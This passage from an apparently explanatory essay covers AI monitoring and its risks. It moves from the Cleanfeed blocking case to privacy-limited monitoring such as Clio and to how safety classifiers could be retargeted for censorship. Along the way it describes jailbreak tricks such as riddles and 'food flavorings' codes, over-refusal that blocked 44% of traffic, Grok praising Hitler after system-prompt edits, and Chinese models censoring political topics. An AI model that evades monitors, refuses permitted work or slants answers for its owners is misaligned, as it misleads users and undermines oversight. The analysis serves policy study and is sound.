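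McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, recalls that the risk of function creep was obvious in 2004, particularly the risk that copyright owners would want to use Cleanfeed. BT's director of internet services said that if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great, BT "would simply cancel the project". He also thought copyright owners were unlikely to choose BT as a defendant.

Seven years later, six film studios, including Twentieth Century Fox and Disney, asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that helped people find and download pirated films. The studios had won a case in 2010 against a nearly identical site, Newzbin. After it closed, Newzbin2 opened at the same web address under unknown operators who seemed to be abroad, and the studios could not reach them. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) describes the BT case as a test case, after which the studios meant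 to pursue the other large providers. Under their draft order, BT could comply by using Cleanfeed. McIntyre quotes a film industry representative who said they had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place".

Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he rejected BT's arguments that the order would amount to general monitoring, which European law forbade, and that it would breach the right to free expression because the law did not clearly provide for it. In a passage McIntyre quotes, the judge called the order clear and precise because it required only "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was feasible and did not claim that it would cost too much. McIntyre concludes that by adopting Cleanfeed, BT had lost the defences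 that the order had no clear legal basis and that BT would not know what it had to do.

The judge settled the details in October. Pinsent Masons' *BT given 14 days to block access to Newzbin2* quotes an order that applied to customers "to whose internet service the system known as Cleanfeed is applied", so the copyright block covered the same customers as the child-protection system. The order also covered any other address whose main purpose was to give access to Newzbin2, and the studios could add such addresses by notifying BT, without returning to court. BT asked for permission to shut Cleanfeed down temporarily for operational reasons. According to Casemine's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc*, the judge refused and required BT to get the studios' consent or the court's permission first.

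In *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another*, Lord Sumption (2018) counted 17 more blocking injunctions that copyright owners had won against the internet providers involved. In 2014 the owners of Cartier and Montblanc obtained the first such order to protect trade marks, although no statute specifically provided for one. The Supreme Court later made rights-holders pay the cost of carrying out each trade-mark order, but Sumption noted that this was modest. The providers didn't seek reimbursement for the blocking equipment, most of which they would have bought anyway for purposes such as blocking child abuse images.

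Cleanfeed's history is less sinister than its use as a warning suggests. A court had already found that the original Newzbin infringed copyright on a large scale, and the studios had to argue their case against BT before a judge. Blocking a piracy site is also very different from blocking an opposition newspaper. Sumption thought that English courts could have made the trade-mark order under long-standing principles about innocent third parties involved in someone else's wrongdoing. Cleanfeed may therefore have made it cheap and easy to order blocking that was already possible.

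### Whether AI monitoring is as cheap to extend

AI developers, like BT, have already paid for their equipment and shown that it works. Adding a target may be even easier for them than for BT, which needed the addresses of the sites to block. Developers can describe an unwanted subject in a sentence and have a language model look for it. They also couldn't easily escape the pressure by switching off their monitoring, because they rely on the same system to catch fraud and cyberattacks.

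Some orders to AI developers would be harder for a court to write than an order to block a website. An order to "flag everyone who seems to be helping with piracy" would require thousands of judgements, many of them wrong, whereas blocking a website only requires checking addresses against a list. A developer could object that such an order was unclear, though BT had lost on that defence. The objection would be weaker against an order that named a website, a book or a person. Poor accuracy might not excuse the developer either. Clayton pointed out that if BT relied on Cleanfeed alone, customers could get round the block by adding an "s" to the "http" in the site's address. The judge held that the order would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of users.

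AI monitoring goes further than Cleanfeed, which blocked pages. Sumption stressed that internet providers did not store or monitor what their customers read, and that the law forbade them to monitor it. He treated them as "mere conduits" and said different considerations might apply to companies more involved in handling content. AI developers store conversations and write half of each one, so they would struggle to claim to be mere conduits. Someone who repurposed their systems could see what people had already asked as well as block future questions. The change could also be harder to detect, because a developer can rewrite an internal monitoring policy without telling anyone, whereas the studios had to go to court in public.

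### From "can be" to "will be"

McIntyre wrote that function creep was "inevitable" once Cleanfeed had proved the concept. One case is too little evidence for that claim, but it does show that BT's confidence was misplaced, and that a promise to switch a system off is unreliable once other people have acquired rights in it.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries from the United States to China. One was Sfera, a facial recognition system that Moscow's metro introduced to make paying fares easier. Police used it to identify protesters and had detained 141 Moscow residents by 2022. Some past protesters reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place. But Amsterdam shut down a welfare-fraud system, SlimmeCheck, after audits found bias. The paper concludes that authoritarian results are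 "not inevitable" and depend on choices by developers and users. Sania and colleagues chose systems with surveillance or policing uses and looked for features that enable repression, leaving the features that might prevent it for later work. Their six cases therefore can't show how often repurposing happens.

To estimate that, a researcher would have to list monitoring systems at the time companies and governments built them and follow them for years, because the cases people remember are the ones that went wrong. The list would include mundane systems such as email spam filters, which scan private messages and could be used to block political newsletters. The researcher would then count how many systems acquired a new use, how many of those uses harmed people, and whether a court, a legislature or an owner made the change.

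The yearly chance that a monitoring system will be seriously repurposed matters because these systems last. At 3% a year, the chance of it happening at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. At 0.5% a year, the 20-year chance is under 10%. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one, which probably differs greatly between a country with independent courts and one without.

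The record for AI chats is short and mixed. A Washington Post review carried by the Daily Herald found only a dozen court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts in the public record, and many of those transcripts came from the users' own devices. The copyright order against OpenAI affected far more people, but the plaintiffs wanted conversations OpenAI already held and did not ask it to search for anything new. The critics' prediction would look much stronger if a court made a developer run its safety classifiers for an outside party, or if a developer began to flag lawful political speech. It would look weaker if developers fought such demands and won, or deleted their logs once the original danger had passed.

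Critics could say that waiting for proof of misuse is a mistake, because a government that has captured a monitoring system can use it against the people trying to take it back. Bostrom makes the same kind of argument for building surveillance in advance. Both sides ask the public to act before a disaster has happened, and a precaution against one disaster makes the other more likely.

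## The case that monitoring can be limited by design and law

A third group doubts that society has to choose between the two disasters. They accept that someone must look for people who use AI to prepare an attack, and that anyone who can read every conversation will be tempted or pressured to misuse that power. They propose building monitoring that finds attackers and reveals little about anyone else.

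An airport sniffer dog can show that a suitcase contains no explosives without revealing the diary inside to its handler. An officer who searches the case by hand will see the diary too. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog and the secret ballot as examples of "structured transparency", which means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and then building a system that enforces the decision.

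Trask and colleagues trace part of the conflict between privacy and security to the "bundling problem", in which people often cannot reveal one fact without revealing others. A driver's licence proves to a barman that a customer is old enough to drink, but it also shows him her address. The reviewer in Tomas's case faced the same problem, since she could not judge one ambiguous sentence without learning about his sleep. They think software can often separate facts that paper documents reveal together.

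### Four limits on monitoring

By default, the developer would study patterns across users rather than individuals. Its software might report that thousands of users asked about unfair dismissal this month, without anyone at the company learning that Tomas was one of them. This limit is meant to prevent browsing, in which an employee or official reads through conversations in case something turns up. It might also reduce chilling effects, but only if users believed the developer followed it.

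The developer would identify someone only when the evidence passed a high threshold, to protect people who set off a classifier by accident. In the earlier hypothetical, a classifier flagged one dangerous person and about a thousand harmless ones in a million conversations. Suppose the developer adds a second automated check before human review, and it clears 99% of the harmless flagged conversations but also 10% of the dangerous ones. Reviewers would then read the conversations of about ten harmless people per million conversations instead of a thousand, but they would miss one in ten of the dangerous people the classifier had flagged.

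Legislators would restrict what anyone may do with the records. Without such a law, the warehouse that dismissed Tomas might ask a court for his chats to use against his claim, even if OpenAI had guarded them carefully. The restriction addresses the kind of function creep that happened with Cleanfeed. BT's assurance that it would cancel the project was not binding, but a law limiting the system to blocking images of child abuse might have given BT a strong argument in court.

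Finally, outsiders could see when someone broke the rules. Anthropic says it logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation in the business data it retains from its most capable models, and that reviewers cannot suppress or modify the log. This should deter a curious employee, but it offers less protection against a decision by Anthropic itself, which runs the system. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, argues that transparency should serve a broader aim rather than be a goal in itself. A record of breaches would help Tomas only if he, a court or a regulator could read it and act on it.

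The four limits depend on one another. A legal restriction achieves little if nobody can detect a breach, and even a perfect access log offers little protection if staff can legally read everything.

### How Anthropic justified Clio

Anthropic tried to put the first limit into practice with Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into groups and shows analysts a summary of each group. The paper *Clio* has a section on why Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and their colleagues built the tool and told the public about it.

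"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" argues that Clio shows how people use and misuse AI, and that the public needs this information to govern AI well. The paper adds that the underlying techniques were not new, since other companies and researchers had already built similar tools for other kinds of text. It considers whether applying such techniques to conversations with an AI system is ethical, and concludes that it is, given Clio's privacy protections and benefits to society. It also expresses hope that openness will encourage other developers to use such tools responsibly.

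The point about existing techniques also supports the critics. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. A government could therefore afford to build its own version without the privacy protections, but it would need a developer's logs to analyse. This makes the developer's decisions about what to store more important than whether it publishes its methods.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse Clio in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties, and they warn that a summary that identifies no individual could still expose something sensitive about a community. Their safeguards are strict access controls, limits on retention, and data minimisation (collecting no more than the task requires). Clio also does not support analysis by geography, which makes it less useful to someone looking for unrest in a particular city. Anthropic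 does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groupings alone, because Clio makes mistakes.

Government access to data came up in consultations with experts on privacy and civil liberties. Access controls would do little against a court order, because a court can order authorised staff to open any data they can access. Storing less data for less time would help more.

### What the law could require

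De Mello Barreto compares two American models for regulating AI misuse, one of which is a duty to report. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to look for it. This distinction matters because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. As one federal appeals court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have applied a similar rule to AI by requiring developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of discovering them.

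A duty to report whatever it finds gives a company a reason to stop looking. De Mello Barreto therefore also considers a duty to keep records, based on the Bank Secrecy Act. The Supreme Court upheld that law partly because it covered specific categories of transaction and had a clear connection to law enforcement. An AI version would likewise cover particular high-risk patterns.

He doubts that the banking precedent would justify recording everything. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave constitutional protection to mobile phone location data, even though phone companies held it. Courts have since asked how revealing the data is, how much it covers and whether people can avoid producing it. Conversations with AI are clearly revealing, and they cover more of life as more people use chatbots. The case for protection is weakest on the last test, because people choose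 to type their questions, but they will have less choice as employers build AI into ordinary work software.

Besides the scanning, deletion and purpose limits described earlier, de Mello Barreto suggests a ban on sending the government unflagged conversations in bulk. Independent boards could check whether monitoring was spreading beyond its original scope, and users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. He presents these as possibilities and concedes that they may be unnecessary. He reasonably argues that companies that have to guess what the law allows may give the government more than it is entitled to, so a clear statute could leave users with more privacy than they have now.

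### Using AI to watch the watchers

Laws need enforcing, and no inspector could check every decision that a large agency or AI company makes. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argued in March 2026 that AI could help. His blog post on Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, came after OpenAI had signed a contract with the US Department of War. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

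Barak notes that authoritarian governments used to need many obedient people. In East Germany, 1% of the population informed for the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. AI agents could do this work without leaking secrets or refusing illegal orders. He imagines the leaders of an AI-run tax agency ordering investigations of their political enemies. Each agent might carry out its audit honestly without ever detecting that someone chose the taxpayer for political reasons.

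But he also argues that AI "can scale oversight and monitoring just as it can scale surveillance". In his tax example, an independent AI system could examine every audit and check whether the government's opponents were audited too often. It could check the conversations that a developer's reviewers choose to open in the same way. Barak also wants developers to build privacy and cryptographic protections into AI, and calls this work urgent. Cryptography can keep data unreadable to anyone without the right key, including the company that stores it.

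Barak thinks the wording of OpenAI's contract matters less than whether the company's safeguards and monitoring work. He thinks they can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect, because surveillance has to happen on a large scale to count as "mass". A government that wants to watch millions of people must make many improper requests, which gives a safeguard many chances to catch it. Biological weapons are different because a single missed weapon could be a catastrophe, and OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke demanded near perfection from safeguards against them.

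The people who order the surveillance may also control the AI system that checks it. Trask and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem", since each overseer must also be overseen. Barak is confident that researchers could learn to measure these risks given enough time, but less confident that they will have it.

### Objections from both sides

Safety advocates object that studying patterns can miss the person they most want to find. To protect privacy, Clio discards any group that contains too few accounts, so it would miss a lone bomb-maker. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

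Supporters of limited monitoring can reply that classifiers could still check every message without showing it to anyone, as a sniffer dog checks every suitcase without opening it. But a dog finds only what it was trained to find, and de Mello Barreto's scheme would likewise scan only for danger signs defined in advance. A rule strict enough to prevent monitoring from being redirected at new targets might also have stopped Anthropic from noticing the attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its monitoring instructions had not mentioned.

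The private systems that AI companies announced in 2026 have another weakness. In OpenAI's design, only the customer receives the full alert. That works well if someone has stolen the customer's login. But if the customer is the attacker, he learns from the alert that he has been detected, and he can decline to share the conversation with OpenAI. OpenAI could still cut him off, but it would have less evidence.

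Critics of monitoring object that a company can lift any limit set by its own policy. Anthropic's safety staff use Clio without the minimum group size and the final privacy check so that they can find and ban individual accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about American politics, voting and democratic participation, and ran Clio on them. Staff found many harmless uses and removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid. The company was looking for disinformation and other harms, but a government that wanted to know who was discussing an election could start by selecting conversations the same way.

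Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is another example, because it overrode zero-retention contracts. After customers objected, Anthropic offered a temporary exception that it "may modify or withdraw", and Tomas has far less bargaining power than a bank. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's private design does not cover personal ChatGPT accounts.

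Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technology can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. One such technology is remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to an outsider what software it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. Updates matter especially here because a company that can change the monitoring software can change what the software looks for. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that even when data is hidden from a company's employees, the company's software still has to read it to scan it. At the time of that comparison, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

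Supporters of limited monitoring can admit that no limit is permanent, since a parliament can repeal a statute and an engineer can replace a program. They only need to show that the limits make misuse slower, more expensive and more public, so that people have time to resist.

### The disputed facts

Part of this disagreement is about values, because people differ on how much privacy they would give up to prevent a rare catastrophe. But the three views also rest on different beliefs about five matters of fact:

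- How much work would it take to turn a safety system against lawful speech? Critics have a stronger case if someone only needs to rewrite a few sentences than if the job takes a specialist team several months.
- What do developers already do with the conversations they see? Their record so far is some guide to whether they will keep to narrow purposes.
- Who can force a developer to hand over conversations, and how often does this happen? Good intentions inside the company offer little protection if courts and agencies can easily get the logs.
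- Can engineers build monitoring that a developer cannot secretly redirect, even if it wants to or a government orders it to? If they can, and the system still catches dangerous users, the case for limited monitoring becomes much stronger.
- Who decides what the system looks for, and can anyone outside the company find out and overrule them?

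## How easily safety classifiers can be turned to censorship

How hard it is to turn a safety classifier against lawful speech depends on where its developers put the rules. Some developers train the rules into the classifier, so changing a rule means retraining the classifier. Others write the rules as ordinary text that the classifier reads each time it checks a message, so anyone who can edit the text can change what the system blocks.

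### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trained rules into classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers begin with a "constitution", which lists in plain English what the classifier should restrict and permit. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier would block far too many innocent questions about chemicals.

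A "helpful-only" language model, which Anthropic has not trained to refuse harmful requests, then writes the training examples. It writes questions that cover every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples and disguises them with known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same request in other forms. The team also adds harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

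Sharma and colleagues train two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's messages. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and, after every word or part of a word, estimates the chance that the whole answer will be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds it.

Anthropic made an early version of its classifiers very strict. Invited testers spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field, and none succeeded. But the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version blocked 95% of a set of test jailbreaks, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of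 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. Attackers had learned to make Claude answer in riddles or call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent by itself. The new classifier therefore reads each answer together with the question. This took about 50% more computing than the old design, so the team added a simpler check that runs first. It applies a simple formula to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing. The finished system uses 40 times less computing than the team's first question-and-answer classifier. When run silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of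 exchanges.

A censor would also value the low false-positive rate, because few people would notice a chatbot that refused one request in 2,000. But the rate would not automatically stay that low for a new subject. It was about 1.74% when Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the original rules, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

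### Classifiers that read the rules as they run

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The operator gives the model a written monitoring policy and a piece of text. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, then labels it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". The larger model fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A small company or a provincial police department could therefore run it without OpenAI seeing the policy or the messages.

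The models make many mistakes. In the hardest test that OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes, a model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every label was right. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, and OpenAI's internal equivalent, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%. On an easier set of moderation examples from 2022, the larger model scored 82.9% on a measure that combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

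OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of time and computing, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner will examine. This makes such a system harder to retarget. If an official edited only the policy that the reasoning model reads, the smaller classifiers would still select messages on the old subjects, and few jokes about the mayor would reach the reasoning model.

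Some classifiers don't take instructions. To redirect one that recognises a single kind of picture, such as OpenAI's classifier for child-abuse images, somebody would have to collect new pictures and retrain it.

### Replacing weapons with criticism of officials

A government could order a chatbot company to keep its monitoring system but replace the rule on weapons instructions with a rule on criticism of public officials.

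If the classifier reads its policy at run time, an employee can replace one paragraph of the policy with another: "Flag any text that criticises, mocks or questions the competence of a public official." She can test the new policy on a few hundred messages, see what the classifier gets wrong and revise the wording. This might take an afternoon and would require no training in machine learning.

If the company has trained the rules into the classifier, it must rewrite both lists, generate new examples, train again and choose a new threshold. It can keep the software that translates and disguises the examples, and the software that stops an answer halfway through. Writing the examples may be easier, because almost any chatbot will write a complaint about a mayor, whereas Anthropic needed a model that would not refuse to write about weapons. But the company would have to remove ordinary people's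 complaints about politicians from its pool of harmless conversations, or the classifier would learn to allow them.

Sharma and colleagues made a milder version of this swap when they rebuilt their classifiers around a new constitution for chemical weapons. They say they can "rapidly adapt to new threat models" by updating the constitution. Their new rules stayed within the same broad field, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a switch from weapons to politics. A company with experienced staff and working software would probably need days or weeks to make that switch.

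The censor could also save money on testing. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its early system and paid them $95,000 in total, because one person with a working recipe for a weapon might kill thousands. A censor can tolerate some leaks as long as most people never see the criticism.

A classifier used for censorship might cost a little more to run. An intermediate version of Cunningham and colleagues' system passed about 10% of traffic on to its more expensive classifier. With a rule about officials, that share would probably be higher, because people discuss politicians more often than nerve agents.

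The hardest part of turning a safety classifier to censorship is deciding what counts as criticism. "The bridge the mayor opened on Tuesday lasted until Thursday" is satire, but it contains no insult and might be a plain statement of fact. A student may quote an opposition leader to refute him. A woman who asks where to report that her street has had no water for nine days is criticising the authorities, but she is also asking for help they may want her to get. Experts can usually agree on whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, and Sharma and colleagues graded answers against lists of specific technical facts. Nobody could write such a list for criticism. The company's own staff would disagree about whether the bridge sentence counts, so a classifier trained on their labels would be inconsistent too.

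New slang would also be hard to catch. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" to refer to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can often work out a code if the user explains it to the chatbot, as an attacker has to do with "food flavorings". But a joke may depend on something that happened last night, which the classifier has never encountered. Someone has to notice the joke and add it to the rules. This takes one more line if the classifier is given a written policy at run time, but new examples and more training if it learned the rules from examples.

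Speakers of some languages would be better protected from this censorship than speakers of others. OpenAI gave its models general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, and at its highest effort setting the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish but only 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI wasn't testing classification, but a model that understands Yoruba poorly will probably censor it poorly too.

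Errors would matter less to a censor than they do to a safety team. Suppose 2% of messages criticise an official, and the retargeted classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 18,000 that criticise an official and 9,800 that don't, so almost two in three flags would be correct. The earlier hypothetical classifier for violence flagged about a thousand harmless conversations for every dangerous one, even though its false-alarm rate was ten times lower. Because criticism is much more common than murder plots, a mediocre classifier can be good enough for a censor when an excellent one would still swamp a safety team with false alarms. A government that wants people to avoid talking about officials may also not mind the 9,800 errors.

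### Filtering data, training the model and controlling it at run time

Classifiers are only one way to censor a chatbot. Ball and Hackemann compare three stages of intervention. A developer can filter the data before training. It can change the model's behaviour in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, for example by rewarding answers preferred by reviewers it has chosen. Or it can control the finished model at run time with classifiers or a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before each conversation.

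| | Filtering training data | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The system used for the initial training | The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) | The running service |
| Computing needed | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
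| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Using a classifier is the easiest way to censor a model, and it changes the model least. The model can still describe a massacre, for example, so the classifier has to detect the description every time. If a developer instead removes every account of the massacre from the training data, the model cannot describe it unless someone tells it what happened.

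Censorship that changes a model only superficially can still completely block its users from getting an answer. If someone uses a chatbot through a website and cannot get past the classifier, a blocked answer is as unavailable to them as one the model never learned. The difference between a blocked answer and an unlearned one matters more for models that people can download, because they can run the model without the company's classifier. They still have to undo the post-training or find a jailbreak.

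Run-time control also suits a censor who expects scrutiny. Ball and Hackemann point out that a developer can add or remove it without retraining. A rule against discussing an opposition candidate could be added a week before an election and removed the week after, and an auditor who tested the model the following month would not find it.

### Censorship in Chinese models

The clearest evidence comes from China, where developers have used all three methods. In August 2023, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, brought in provisional rules for generative AI. They require output to follow "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity, social stability or the government's authority.

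Ball and Hackemann get most of the details from journalists. McMorrow and Hu reported in the Financial Times in 2024 that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" information from training data and building a set of forbidden keywords. According to Lin (2024), the regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers. They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

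This procedure looks much like a safety evaluation, and the Chinese tests differ mainly in their definition of what is dangerous. A developer concerned about bomb-making also writes questions the model should answer safely and questions it should refuse, then counts the mistakes.

Run-time filters seem to catch some of what training misses. Financial Times journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Others have reported the same behaviour from DeepSeek. A separate filter probably checked the answer and withdrew it. This censorship is crude, because the user learns that the model could answer and that somebody did not want it to. Anthropic's output classifier checks each word as the model produces it, so a censor with similar technology could often stop an answer before anything interesting appeared.

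Ball and Hackemann cite several later, more systematic studies, including Naseh and colleagues (2025) and Qiu and colleagues (2026), as evidence that Chinese chatbots avoid topics such as the Tiananmen massacre and promote the Party's positions on issues such as Taiwan. A slanted answer is harder for a user to notice than a refusal. Ball and Hackemann add that existing tests of censorship mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese politics or historical figures, which makes it hard to compare Chinese models fairly with those of other countries.

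Censorship can also spread without anyone ordering it. Researchers have found that Western models withhold some information when people ask in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the available Chinese text, which the Chinese government has heavily influenced. If they are right, a Western developer would have censored its model by accident, and an audit of its monitoring policy would not reveal the cause.

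The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank, studied AI censorship more broadly. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025), a summary of its report on ASPI's own website, states that AI now performs much of China's online censorship and that Chinese models censor sensitive images as well as text. It also states that the government funds research on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages so it can monitor and control what people say online, including outside China. If so, speakers of these languages may soon lose whatever protection they get from models understanding their languages poorly.

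ASPI is not a neutral observer, because it wants democratic governments to stop buying politically filtered models, but its findings are consistent with the rules and test sets that Lin describes. They also suggest that the main cause is demand. ASPI found that the government had created a market for faster and cheaper censorship tools by requiring companies to censor.

### Grok and pressure from the US government

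Chatbots in democracies can also change to suit powerful people. In 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, including some about left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann say Grok was also deliberately altered to promote Musk's politics, including claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The changes apparently came from edits to Grok's system prompt. Outsiders who see only the changed answers cannot tell who ordered the edits or why.

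The edits had effects xAI presumably did not want. After an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler and disputed the number of people killed in the Holocaust. An edit to a system prompt takes minutes, but it can affect answers on subjects its writer never considered. These failures were obvious and attracted attention, but a more careful edit that only made Grok slightly less willing to criticise one politician might have gone unnoticed.

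The US government has also tried to influence what models say. Ball and Hackemann report growing pressure from the Trump administration on technology companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters could say that these demands correct a political bias the companies introduced. Even if they are right, a developer that changes its model to please the government gives officials some influence over what millions of people read.

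American law restrains censorship by the government more than censorship by companies. Ball and Hackemann think the Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering a company to censor its model. But the First Amendment's protection of free speech might to some extent cover an owner who deliberately slants a model. An American who sues over chatbot censorship may therefore have a better chance against an official than against a company's owner.

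### Whether safety research caused any of this

None of these cases shows that a censor copied a safety team's work, and all of them would probably have happened even if Anthropic had never trained a classifier. China controlled newspapers and search engines long before chatbots existed, and keyword lists are much older than language models. Grok's behavior changed because of edits to its system prompt, which companies also use for harmless things like setting a chatbot's tone.

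Safety research could still have made censorship cheaper or more accurate. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's preferences, and Ball and Hackemann regard the Chinese refusal tests as a repurposing of this kind of training. The tests show that censors and safety teams want similar things from a model, but not where the censors learned how to get them. Chinese companies needed post-training anyway to make their chatbots useful, so it is hard to say how much credit or blame safety research deserves.

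OpenAI's own figures for gpt-oss-safeguard allow a rough estimate of how much its safety work would help a censor. OpenAI made the tool by further training gpt-oss, an ordinary open model, to apply written policies. This raised the larger model's accuracy from 32.5% to 46.3% in the test with several policies at once, but its score on the 2022 moderation set rose only from 80.4% to 82.9%. The safety work would therefore help a censor with a long list of rules more than one with a single simple rule, who could have done nearly as well with the ordinary model. Evidence that a government or its contractor was running gpt-oss-safeguard with a political policy would greatly strengthen the causal argument.

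The word "safety" may help censors. A company's engineers might object to a list of forbidden opinions but accept a safety test that screens for the same opinions. According to ASPI, the Chinese government has adopted a definition of AI safety that puts regime security above human wellbeing.

### OpenAI's limits on information about past attacks

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced restrictions that are harder to judge. They followed a wrongful-death lawsuit and criticism of how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. One restriction limits what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*, headline).

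Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the limit covers "reconstructions of past mass attacks", including what weapons and equipment the attackers used and how they got them. It also covers detailed comparisons of the harm done that could "amplify an attacker's notoriety". People can still ask ChatGPT to help them understand an attack, its effects on victims and the warning signs, according to Moise (2026), in *OpenAI înăsprește regulile ChatGPT pentru adolescenți*.

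Journalists, courts and official inquiries have already published much of the information that OpenAI is limiting, so the company can't make the facts of a famous shooting secret. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, aim to keep non-experts from getting detailed technical help that they could not easily find or check for themselves. OpenAI's defenders could argue that ChatGPT gathers scattered details in seconds, and that a would-be attacker should at least have to do his own research. The concern about notoriety is a reason to limit even information that would not help anyone carry out an attack.

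The October rule also shifts from judging danger to restricting a subject. In April, OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to distinguish historical or political talk about violence from talk that might be dangerous. Under the October rule, a historical question can be off limits even when nothing suggests that the person asking is dangerous. The rules for teenagers are stricter still. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from them even when a question "appears harmless". An adult whom OpenAI's software mistakes for a teenager has to give up some privacy to get the normal version back, by proving his age through an outside company, Persona.

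The limits on what ChatGPT says about past attacks are censorship in the broad sense, but they are much milder than a ban on discussing a trade union. OpenAI announced them publicly, they are aimed at violence, and people can look the facts up elsewhere. They would be hard to call a human rights violation under Ball and Hackemann's first test of misuse. Yet campaigners on both sides of the gun control debate need to know whether an attacker bought his rifle legally, which is often the central fact in their argument. If ChatGPT treats that question as a request for how he got the weapon, it will withhold a politically important fact that any newspaper would print.

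Some of the new measures depend on what a user has written before. Tabletowo's *Nowe ograniczenie w ChatGPT. OpenAI wreszcie bierze na siebie odpowiedzialność?* reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with people whose earlier conversations contained warning signs of violence. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A historian writing a book about school shootings could easily look fixated and might then get less complete answers than a colleague who asked the same question. Unless OpenAI told her about the earlier flag, she could not know that anything was missing.

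## How AI developers investigate accounts and share what they find

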